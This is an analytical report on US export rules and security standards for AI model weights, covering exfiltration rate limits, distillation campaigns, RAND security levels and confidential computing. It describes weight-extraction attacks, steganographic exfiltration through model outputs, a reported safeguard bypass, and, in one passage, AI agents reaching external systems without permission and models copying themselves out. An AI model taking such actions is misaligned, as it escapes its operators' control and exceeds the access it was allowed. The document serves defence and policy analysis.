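BIS added three rules on handling 4E091 weights in paragraph 15(c). The first requires operators to store them on "dedicated devices not used by, or hosting the data of, other organizations." Two developers that rent space from the same cloud company therefore can't keep their models on one storage system, even in separate encrypted folders. An intruder who breaks into one customer's account then won't find another customer's model on the same machine.

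The rule is clear for drives but much less clear for accelerators. While a model answers questions, its weights sit in the accelerator's memory, along with the text that customers have sent it. If holding weights in memory counts as storing them, a chip that serves a bank's staff is hosting another organisation's data and breaks the rule. BIS can't have meant that, because it expressly allowed operators to sell access to models. The sensible reading is that the rule covers drives and other lasting storage. But then it doesn't address the main worry of the Malaysian company with thirty customers, which was data left behind in shared chips.

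### The six-month threshold

The other two rules concern how fast data can leave. An operator must review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, directly or indirectly. For each one, it must decide what output rate the interface needs for its legitimate purpose, monitor the actual rate, and block anything faster. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights in six months or less, the operator may offer access only through a "narrow, well-defined API" (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program can make of another. It must also review and secure that API against extraction attacks.

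For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, the threshold is the size of the weights divided by six months:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes a second

Language models produce text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. An English token takes up about four bytes, so 63 kilobytes a second is about 16,000 tokens a second. A chatbot that writes 20 tokens a second for each reader passes that rate with about 800 simultaneous readers.

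Real services exceed BIS's threshold by a wide margin. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 and R1 models produced 168 billion tokens in one day in February 2025. At four bytes per token, that is 672 gigabytes, almost exactly the size of either 671-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. Sending that much data at the threshold rate would take six months. DeepSeek also reported that one eight-chip server could generate about 14,800 tokens a second, so even a service running on two such servers could exceed the threshold for a trillion-parameter model.

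BIS let operators choose whatever data rate their service needed, so a busy service would not have broken the rule. BIS used the six-month figure as a trigger for stricter requirements on the API. A fixed cap of 63 kilobytes a second would have made commercial use of large models impossible. When a service has to send out so much data, the operator can't protect the weights by measuring the volume and has to control what the data contains.

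A narrow API accepts a prompt and returns text, without letting the customer open files or run programs on the server. Even then, small details of the design can leak weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using only ordinary API requests. The API had let customers see and adjust the probabilities that the model gave to particular tokens, which was enough to reconstruct the layer. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs afterwards. The attack reached only one layer, but a review should find flaws of this kind.

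A harder threat is an intruder who already controls the inference server. He could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers and collect them through a customer account. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al., 2025) proposes a defence in which a second, trusted machine recomputes a sample of the answers and flags any that the model would have been unlikely to give. In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, the defence slowed the theft by a factor of more than 200. RAND's security levels grade protection by the strongest attacker it should stop, and an intruder with these skills belongs near the top of that scale.

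The rate rule is most useful for interfaces that customers never see. An administrator's text terminal may need only 2 kilobytes a second, and at that rate, copying out a terabyte would take almost 16 years. Limiting the terminal to that speed has almost no drawbacks, and it prevents an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password but can't change the limit from copying the weights quickly. Anthropic adopted a similar measure in May 2025, when it announced limits on the outbound bandwidth of the systems that hold its models' weights.

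Backup and deployment links are harder to fit to the rule. They exist to move entire models, and at one gigabyte a second the transfer takes 17 minutes, which is far too fast to meet the six-month threshold. But a link that copies files isn't an API in the usual sense, and BIS gave only inference and fine-tuning as examples. An operator could probably comply by building a small transfer service that only sends encrypted weights to a fixed list of machines.

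BIS also applied the threshold to each interface separately. Ten interfaces could each send 60 kilobytes a second and stay below the threshold for a one-terabyte model, but an intruder who used all ten could take the whole model in about 19 days. Applying the threshold to the total data leaving the secure area would have closed this gap.

### Compression and smaller models

The threshold shrinks in proportion to the size of the file, which a thief can reduce. Developers often store weights at 16 or 8 bits each, but rounding them to 4 bits usually costs a model only a little of its ability. A spy who can run commands on the server could round 8-bit weights to 4 bits first and steal half as much data.

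| Model and format | Size | Rate that extracts it in six months | In text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 16 bits each | 2 TB | 127 KB a second | 32,000 a second |
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 1 TB | 63 KB a second | 16,000 a second |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits each | 500 GB | 32 KB a second | 7,900 a second |
| 100 billion parameters, 8 bits each | 100 GB | 6.3 KB a second | 1,600 a second |
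| 100 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 50 GB | 3.2 KB a second | 790 a second |

BIS did not say which format an operator should assume. An operator that stored its weights at 16 bits could limit an interface to 120 kilobytes a second and claim to be under the threshold, although a thief who compressed the weights to 4 bits would need only seven weeks to copy them out. A careful operator would base its calculation on the smallest version still worth stealing.

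Text also carries less data than its size suggests. If a model chooses among about 130,000 tokens, each token can encode at most 17 bits, or roughly two bytes. Hiding a terabyte in text would take about twice as many tokens as the simple calculation implies, and far more if the text also had to read naturally. The six-month rule can still be useful, but an assessor's answer could be several times higher or lower depending on the assumptions.

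### Distillation

A rival can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. The method, called distillation, is to send the model a large number of questions and train another model on the answers. The result is a different model that imitates the original, mainly in the areas the questions covered, whereas someone who steals the weights gets an exact copy. Developers also use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

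No storage rule prevents this kind of copying, because the copier uses the narrow API as its designers intended. The rate rule doesn't help much either, because six months at the threshold for a one-terabyte model comes to 250 billion tokens, more than in the largest campaign a laboratory has described in detail.

Anthropic described that campaign in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per answer, the three developers collected about 32 billion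 tokens in total, about an eighth of the amount above.

Other laboratories have made similar claims. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected came from DeepSeek. In a memo to the US House committee on China in February 2026, it said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, for example by using third-party services that hid the source of the requests. The same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini models reveal their full reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Google said it had spotted the attempt as it happened.

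These are accusations from competitors with a commercial interest in tighter rules, and outsiders can't check the account data behind them. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in 2025 that they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though their web data contained some. The number of exchanges shows that someone asked the questions, but not how much the answers improved the resulting models. Still, three American laboratories reported the practice within a few weeks of each other, so it is probably common.

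The defences against distillation are checks on customers, limits on each account, and monitoring for similar questions sent from thousands of accounts. BIS came closest to requiring these defences in paragraph 15(b), which covers usage records, but it did not ask operators to look for distillation.

### What governs the export of closed weights now

Mondaq warned in July 2026 that, because 4E091 was still in the federal code, BIS could revive it without notice by reversing its decision not to enforce it. A new rule ended that possibility on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review, the rule removed 4E091, along with the provision that had extended it to models trained abroad and the licence exception for companies from partner countries.

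In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of that rule, BIS concentrates on who may use the computing power that trains and runs advanced models. No published US rule now requires a licence for closed weights merely because they belong to an advanced model. Three other kinds of control remain:

- **General prohibitions.** The EAR restrict exports to embargoed countries, to parties on the Entity List and for certain military and weapons uses, even when an item has no control number of its own. These limits probably apply to closed American weights.
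- **Letters to individual companies.** BIS can inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without publishing anything.
- **Conditions on chips.** Under the January 2026 policy on chips for China, Mondaq reports, cloud companies that receive the chips must promise not to transfer model weights trained on them.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

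Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department acted after a report of a way to bypass the models' safeguards, which could have given users access to the models' full ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group might distill Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised that issue with it.

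The June letter was much broader than 4E091 in one respect, because the department treated answering a foreigner's question as an export in itself. BIS had designed 4E091 to control copies of the weights and had left customers free to use the models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the underlying difficulty that the weights stay in the United States while companies sell the models' capabilities worldwide.

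The legal basis for the letter is doubtful. One of the two provisions the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction, and *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the limits on both models on 30 June. In July, however, Mondaq still described Mythos as available only to approved US institutions.

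Without Supplement No. 10, an American developer could now place its newest weights in a data centre that an Emirati company owns and runs, and no published rule on weights would require dedicated drives or a limit on output. A licence for the chips in that building might impose such conditions, and the developer has its own reasons to guard a model that was so expensive to build. A letter like the one to Anthropic could stop the transfer, but only if it arrived before the weights left.

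### Do open models make the control pointless?

Critics can fairly ask why a government should guard a closed model's weights if anyone can download an open model that is nearly as good. The gap between open and closed models is now short. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. Mondaq, which reports both findings, says Moonshot's Kimi K3 may have narrowed the gap further.

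BIS had partly anticipated this objection, since 4E091 exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one. The control was meant to delay a capability's spread by however many months closed models were ahead of open ones, not to keep it secret for good.

Those six months can matter because a model that finds unknown software flaws is most dangerous before defenders have used it, or a similar model, to find and repair the same flaws. The delay gives them time to repair some of them. Someone who steals the weights can also run the model without monitoring, without an account that the developer can close, and can train away its refusals. The same is true of anyone who downloads an open model, but only once an equally capable one exists. Open models that are six months behind in overall ability may also be further behind in a particular field, such as cyber attack.

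The size of the gap also helps explain why BIS chose six months for the rate rule. A thief who needs that long to extract a model will finish about when an equally good one becomes available for free. A rate that allowed extraction in three months would be enough if open models were only three months behind, but six months would be far too short if closed models pulled two years ahead.

Distillation complicates the argument for both sides. If Chinese developers have kept up partly by training on American models' answers, the gap is short partly for that reason and would widen if the laboratories stopped them. But as long as this training continues, guarding the weights protects less than it appears to.

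The objection is stronger against the location rule in paragraph 8 than against the handling rules in paragraph 15(c). Separate drives and rate limits cost little compared with a training run, so they are worth having even if they protect a lead of only a few months. Paragraph 8 would have kept the best closed models out of data centres owned and run by companies in most of the world. Those companies can now download a Chinese model that is half a year behind and run it wherever they like.

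## Security levels: which attacker each set of measures can stop

BIS required guards, rate limits and FedRAMP High in Supplement No. 10 without stating which attackers these measures had to stop. A government that sets security conditions has to decide which attackers it has in mind, because a burglar, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service call for very different defences. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American policy research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale, which grades protection from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5.

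### How RAND made the scale

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. It sorted attackers into five categories by the staff, time and money they could put into one operation, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover. RAND included a method if it found a real attack of that kind, if most of the experts who commented thought such an attack likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that were not public.

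The experts then estimated how likely each attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic security. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and a score of 5 means more than 80 percent.

| Method | Amateur | Lone professional | Criminal gang or insider | Ordinary state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
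| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Training a spy to get hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reading signals that equipment gives off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Distilling the model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

These scores apply to a single attempt, and RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 ordinary operations a year. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with a 20 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 89 percent of the time. Real attempts on one company would not be fully independent, because a defender who notices the first will be better prepared for the second.

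The scores are rounded expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. RAND warns that its estimates may be too low because many state attacks never become public. The distillation score already looks doubtful after the campaigns Anthropic described in 2026, though RAND had marked it as one that could change quickly.

RAND's table lists nine attack methods that are likely to be feasible only for states, although its text gives the number as eight. They include placing a spy on the staff, using an investment to gain leverage over the company, and carrying out an armed break-in. A company that prepares only for criminals could easily overlook all nine.

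### The five levels

Each level is the protection needed against one category of attacker, and it includes all the measures of the lower levels.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Measures that first appear at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited skill, several days, $1,000 | Encrypted weights; a second factor at sign-in |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; hardware security keys; outside security reviews |
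| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Dedicated devices for weights; restricted software interfaces; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state resources | Confidential computing; output limits enforced by hardware; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with decades of state preparation | A completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

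From SL3 upwards, the defender has to assume that the attacker already has some access, perhaps as an employee. The defender responds mainly by reducing the number of people and programs that can access the weights. At SL4, the defender also enforces these limits in hardware at the most important points instead of relying on software. The number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

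RAND defined SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. It also said the levels were not meant to be a standard. A government could use them to decide how much protection to ask for, but would have to write its own compliance tests.

RAND's scale covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. This matters for export conditions because a data centre could reach SL5 and still rent its chips to a front company for a foreign army.

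RAND also mostly assumed that a hostile state was foreign and working in secret. It warned that organisations have a much harder time defending themselves in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. Many of the sites BIS wanted to regulate would have been in countries whose governments Washington did not fully trust.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a drive or a cable. A chip has to decrypt them before it can use them, and anyone who controls the server may then be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing, which can also keep customers apart on shared chips, is meant to prevent this in four steps:

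1. The chip uses a secret key, built in by its manufacturer, to sign a report on the firmware and software it is running. This step is called attestation.
2. The owner of the weights compares the report with a list of approved software.
3. If they match, the owner sends a decryption key over a channel that only the protected hardware can read.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, runs the model and encrypts whatever leaves.

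An American developer could use this method to run a model in a Malaysian company's building without giving the company's administrators a readable copy. If the administrators changed the software, attestation would fail and the developer could withhold the key. BIS relied instead on the ownership rule in paragraph 8.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next big step in protecting weights, though in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production. Chip makers have since improved it, but gaps remain. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, identify three:

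- **Dependence on the host.** On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area of the server's ordinary processor. A flaw in that processor can therefore expose the accelerator.
- **Physical attack.** Manufacturers exclude it from the threats they promise to resist.
- **Combined operations.** An attacker may be able to send weights out by combining several operations, each of which the owner has approved.

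Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated a physical attack in October 2025. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and recovered the keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. They could then make an unprotected system look protected, including one with an Nvidia accelerator.

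To do this, an attacker needs access to the server, which is hard for an outsider to get but easy for the company that owns the building. Confidential computing is therefore weaker against a dishonest operator than the four steps suggest. A site whose owner the developer did not trust would still need cameras, sealed racks and independent guards.

One proposed remedy leaves the server's processor out entirely. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the accelerator controls access to its own memory and checks the sequence of tasks it receives. Huawei researchers built it for the company's Ascend chips, which BIS wanted foreign operators to remove. Alternatively, developers could run only a small set of programs that they have checked for leaks, singly and in combination. This requires no new chips but complicates the developers' work. Manufacturers take years to add security features, so a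 buyer that wants them by 2029 has to ask well in advance.

### Where Supplement No. 10 falls on the scale

BIS did not assign the supplement to a security level, so the placements below are approximate. They match each requirement to the level at which RAND first lists a similar measure.

| Requirement (paragraph) | Nearest level | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records (15(b)) | SL2 | RAND wants records that nobody can edit |
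| Yearly outside assessment (14(b)) | SL2 | RAND also asks for outside penetration tests |
| Guards or a perimeter alarm (14(f)) | SL2 to SL3 | RAND adds sweeps for intruders and hidden devices at SL3 |
| Tests of the building's defences (14) | SL3 | Very similar |
| Insider-threat programme (18(c)) | SL3 | Very similar |
| Dedicated devices and narrow APIs (15(c)) | SL3 | BIS covered only 4E091 weights |
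| Limits on output rates (15(c)) | SL4, in weaker form | RAND wants hardware to enforce the limits |
| FedRAMP High (14) | SL4 | Same standard |
| Checks on owners (3 and 13) | SL4 | BIS looked mainly for ties to embargoed countries |
| Exclusion of suppliers (3) | SL3 to SL5 | At SL5, RAND allows only internal or extremely reliable suppliers |
| Three sections of a military building standard (14(f)) | A small part of SL5 | RAND wants protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

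A data centre that met every clause would probably have been close to SL3. It should have stopped most criminals and many dishonest employees. It would not reliably have stopped a foreign intelligence service, although BIS wrote the rules largely with hostile states in mind.

RAND's tables list FedRAMP High at SL4, but it is only one of dozens of measures there, and operators can meet it without the others. In 2025, for example, Amazon and Google offered Anthropic's Claude models to US agencies through cloud services authorised at FedRAMP High. That authorisation is evidence of careful general security, but it does not require an operator to use confidential computing or to try to steal its own model weights, both of which RAND expects at SL4.

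None of the 19 paragraphs mentions confidential computing, specialised hardware for every external connection, or a delay for human review before sensitive data leaves. BIS required a "defense-in-depth framework" without saying how many independent layers it should contain. The NSA information sheet that BIS made compulsory covers some of these omissions. It advises operators to isolate the storage of weights and to protect the hardware against leaking signals, but it asks for the hardware protection only "where feasible", which gives operators a lot of room to do less.

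The supplement also lacks most of the SL5 measures, including an isolated network and close supervision of everyone who enters. Requiring an isolated network would have defeated the programme's purpose, because the data centres were supposed to serve customers over the internet.

BIS did better against some methods that only states are likely to use. Its ownership rules could have caught a hostile investor, and its API reviews addressed attempts to extract weights through ordinary requests. Its vetting of past employers might have caught a poorly prepared spy, though not a carefully chosen one. BIS could have brought the whole package closer to SL4 by adding confidential computing and hardware-enforced limits for the most advanced weights. Operators could then have bought suitable equipment when they built the site.

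### What developers claim about their own security

The companies that own the most valuable weights have not claimed SL5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger protection against criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers. Its policy did not cover states that specifically target the company, and a revision earlier that month had also excluded sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 covers insiders up to the level of a research team member. Anthropic was therefore claiming something close to SL3, but with weaker protection against its own staff.

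Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's scale to recommend security levels for AI developers in general. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction, and up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations do not show which level Google has reached.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required security controls for any model the company rated "High" for a dangerous capability. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent that rating in July 2025 and said the necessary safeguards were in place. It described its controls in general terms and did not claim a RAND level, so an outsider cannot easily compare them with the other two companies' controls. All three revise their frameworks often, and these 2025 statements are not good evidence of how well they protect their newest models.

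Outside assessments of the laboratories' security are scarce. In *Security*, an undated talk, the director of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that some might have started on SL4. The task force is a non-profit project that works with the laboratories' security staff, so its director has unusually good informal knowledge, but the director presented this as a personal estimate, not an audit result. The estimate suggests that BIS was asking some foreign operators for about as much protection as American developers had, or slightly more.

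### Known leaks and breaches

The best-known leaks of advanced weights involved people who had permission to use them. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of a model that the French developer had shared with that customer. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's systems. RAND cites both cases and counts at least one, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the best models of its time.

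The Mistral case is more relevant to data centres abroad, because the leak came from an organisation that ran the model on the developer's behalf or for its own use. Dedicated drives and a narrow API could have made such a leak much harder, but checks on the customer's nationality would probably have made no difference.

Other breaches affected developers without exposing model weights, as far as is publicly known. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum the year before and read about the design of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken the names and email addresses of some API customers from its supplier Mixpanel, details that are useful for phishing.

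Google's most serious public case involved an insider. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied hundreds of confidential files about AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account while he was involved with Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors said pasting the material into a notes application and converting it to PDF files helped him avoid detection. A terabyte of model weights would be too large to copy this way, so limits on outgoing data protect weights better than they protect designs.

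These cases are a poor guide to how often states steal weights. A successful intelligence service would leave no public trace, and national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they know about never become public.

In incidents in 2026, AI agents reached external systems without permission, so the threat may also come from the workload itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. They expect many defences against states to work against such a model too, but their draft contains no measures specifically for misbehaving models.

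### Is SL5 attainable?

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national-security agencies. The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 and published version 0.1 of its standard a year later. The task force wants American laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

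The draft, like the BIS supplement, builds on the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, including special buildings and chips. Its main elements are:

- **A separate network.** The laboratory develops, trains and uses its models on a network with no outside connection. Links between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers.
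- **Weight enclaves.** Systems that touch the most sensitive weights sit in smaller isolated zones, each inside one building. They run only signed code, and a physical limit on bandwidth should prevent theft even if other defences fail.
- **Intelligence-grade buildings.** Facilities follow applicable parts of the US rules for secret intelligence rooms, and racks that process the weights have shielding against leaking signals.
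- **Graded vetting.** Staff fall into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected zones unescorted, and two people must be present.

Experts disagree about whether such measures would work. Some told RAND that its SL3 measures were already enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Neither side has much public evidence, because the attacks that would settle the question are secret.

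Commercial use is a separate difficulty for SL5. RAND exempts models that serve customers from its isolated network and calls for more research on how to protect them at that level. The task force designed its draft mainly for a laboratory that uses AI to automate its own research, where most of the model's value comes from internal work. A company could not offer its newest model to millions of people over the internet from an isolated network, though it could keep that model inside and sell access to an older one.

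The effect on research could be large. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Under the draft, any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the bandwidth limit must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. As a speculative alternative, they suggest synchronising the sites once a day by physical delivery, compared with 8,640 times a day for a cluster that synchronises every ten seconds.

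If SL5 made a laboratory 20 percent slower, the laboratory would lose six months of progress over 30 months. That is about the lead American closed models had over the best Chinese open ones in mid-2026. A thief who copied the weights could eliminate the same lead in a day. The case for SL5 therefore depends heavily on how likely theft is without it and on whether competitors have to accept the same delay.

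Supporters of Security Level 5 (SL5) want governments to share the work of reaching it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. He argues that AI will also make less wealthy attackers more dangerous. On the present course, developers will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

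Staff vetting may be harder to solve with money. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can screen people well enough without government help, since it lacks the powers and intelligence files behind an official clearance. An American laboratory could ask its own government for help. A data-centre company in Malaysia or the Gulf would have to ask a foreign government to investigate its staff, or rely on its host government, which the developer may be worried about.

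## Three legal forms: published standard, individual licence, list of approved companies

BIS needs a legal way to impose security conditions on companies in other countries. Since 2024 it has used three: a published standard that any eligible company could try to meet, individual licences that set terms for particular buyers, and a list of companies that may receive chips without a licence. G42, the Abu Dhabi company that gave up its Huawei equipment, would have been an obvious applicant under the published standard. It has since won approval through both an individual licence and the list.

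All three forms depend on the exporter needing permission. Before November 2026, BIS was enforcing its licence requirement for the most advanced chips only for certain countries and companies, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The countries were those in Groups D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5, apart from close partners. The companies were those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were in D:4, so BIS could bargain over security with data centres there. Malaysia was in none of these groups, so a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could usually buy Nvidia's best chips without promising BIS anything about its guards or networks.

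### The published standard

When BIS opened the Data Center VEU programme on 2 October 2024, it asked applicants to explain their security measures and judged each explanation on its merits. In January 2025, it specified the required measures itself in Supplement No. 10 and split VEU status into national and universal versions.

Each version came with limits on the number of chips. The White House said national status would let a company buy computing power equal to about 320,000 advanced chips over two years. An ordinary country outside the close partners would have had about 50,000 chips for all its other large buyers from 2025 to 2027. A company that wanted a very large data centre therefore had a strong reason to accept the security conditions.

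The limits on universal status were percentages of the company's own computing power. Besides staying under the 25 and 7 percent ceilings outside the partner countries, a company with headquarters in the United States had to keep at least half at home. For an American cloud company with a million H100s, the limits worked out as follows:

- at least 500,000 chips in the United States
- at most 250,000 outside the United States and its partners
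- at most 70,000 in any one country in that outer group, such as Malaysia or the UAE

The company would have had to build in at least four outer countries to use its full 250,000 chips. Once it reached the ceiling in Malaysia, it could add 7,000 chips there only if it added 93,000 elsewhere. The percentages limited how much the United States could lose if a host government changed sides or the security failed, and they applied no matter how well the company guarded the Malaysian site.

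There is no public record of BIS approving any operator under either version, probably because the programme did not last long enough. Seven months after it opened, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies in much of the world then had no licence requirement to avoid, so they had nothing to gain from applying. The January 2026 deadline for most of the site conditions passed without anyone having to meet them, so nobody knows from experience how many applicants would have passed, how long BIS would have taken, or which conditions it would have waived.

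### Individual licences in the Gulf

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 and to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department said the approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements and that BIS would monitor compliance, but it did not publish the requirements.

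These were large approvals. At a conservative estimate of 40,000 TPP per chip, 35,000 chips come to 1.4 billion TPP, equivalent to about 88,000 H100s. That is more than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to an ordinary country over three years, though much less than a company with national status could have bought.

Outsiders can't tell what either company promised in return. The licences may require FedRAMP High, a ban on Huawei equipment and separate drives for model weights, or none of these. BIS could easily have copied clauses from Supplement No. 10, which was still in the federal code when it issued the licences. The terms are unpublished partly because the Export Control Reform Act generally requires the government to keep licence applications confidential unless it decides that disclosure is in the national interest. The government can still publish a summary of the security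 terms, as it published the number of chips.

In September 2025, Microsoft obtained separate licences for its own data centres in the UAE. It announced roughly how much computing power they covered and said it had met stricter safeguards, but it did not publish the conditions either. A third company planning a data centre in Abu Dhabi would learn from these cases that approval was possible, but not which safeguards it would need.

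### Chips for China: published questions, unpublished answers

In its January 2026 policy on chips for China, BIS published much more about what an application must contain. The main conditions for case-by-case review are:

- **Performance.** The chip must score below 21,000 TPP and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 scores about 16,000 and has 4,800. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, only just qualifies.
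- **Volume.** The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the total sent to customers in the United States for use there. BIS counts from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the application.
- **Supply.** Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from chips meant for them.
- **Customer screening.** The recipient must have procedures to keep military users and other prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list intended remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
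- **Model weights.** A recipient that rents out the chips must not transfer weights trained on them to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States must test a sample from every shipment there before export.

The volume rule would let China have up to 500,000 H200s if American customers had bought a million. The cap rises with American sales, and it does not limit how many chips one Chinese company may hold. The laboratory test can detect an exporter shipping a better chip than it declared, but the test does not cover the data centre that receives the chips.

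Site security gets the least attention. In its summary, BIS says the recipient must have demonstrated "sufficient security procedures", but the operative paragraph only requires the exporter to "describe the physical security" of the recipient. BIS can refuse a licence if the description is poor, but it sets no minimum standard. The certifications do not cover the security of the recipient's network, apart from screening who may use it.

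This is weaker than what BIS had asked of data centres in friendlier countries a year earlier. A buyer in Beijing can't be independent of China, and the Chinese government can order it to hand over chips or models regardless of its security measures. BIS therefore relied on limits to the quality and number of the chips. Unlike the rules on customers and model weights, those limits work even if the recipient breaks its promises.

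Press reports in March 2026 described a draft rule for the rest of the world that would have set tiers of conditions, stricter for larger purchases. Buyers could have known in advance which conditions to expect at each size. The administration did not issue the draft, and the rule it published in November contains no tiers.

### The approved list for the United Arab Emirates

On 10 July 2026 BIS created a list of recipients in the UAE that may receive advanced chips without a licence. The list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR, has three groups:

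- **Government agencies**, including the defence ministry and the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors are not covered.
- **Two Emirati companies**, G42 and Core42, its cloud business.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, but BIS says it intends to favourably review applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

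The rule sets no security standard for data centres. A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, has 30 days to decide, and BIS must notify the company within five days of the decision. BIS promises a "case-by-case assessment" that considers the applicant's compliance record and abilities, but does not say what record or abilities it requires. There was no published test for the American companies either.

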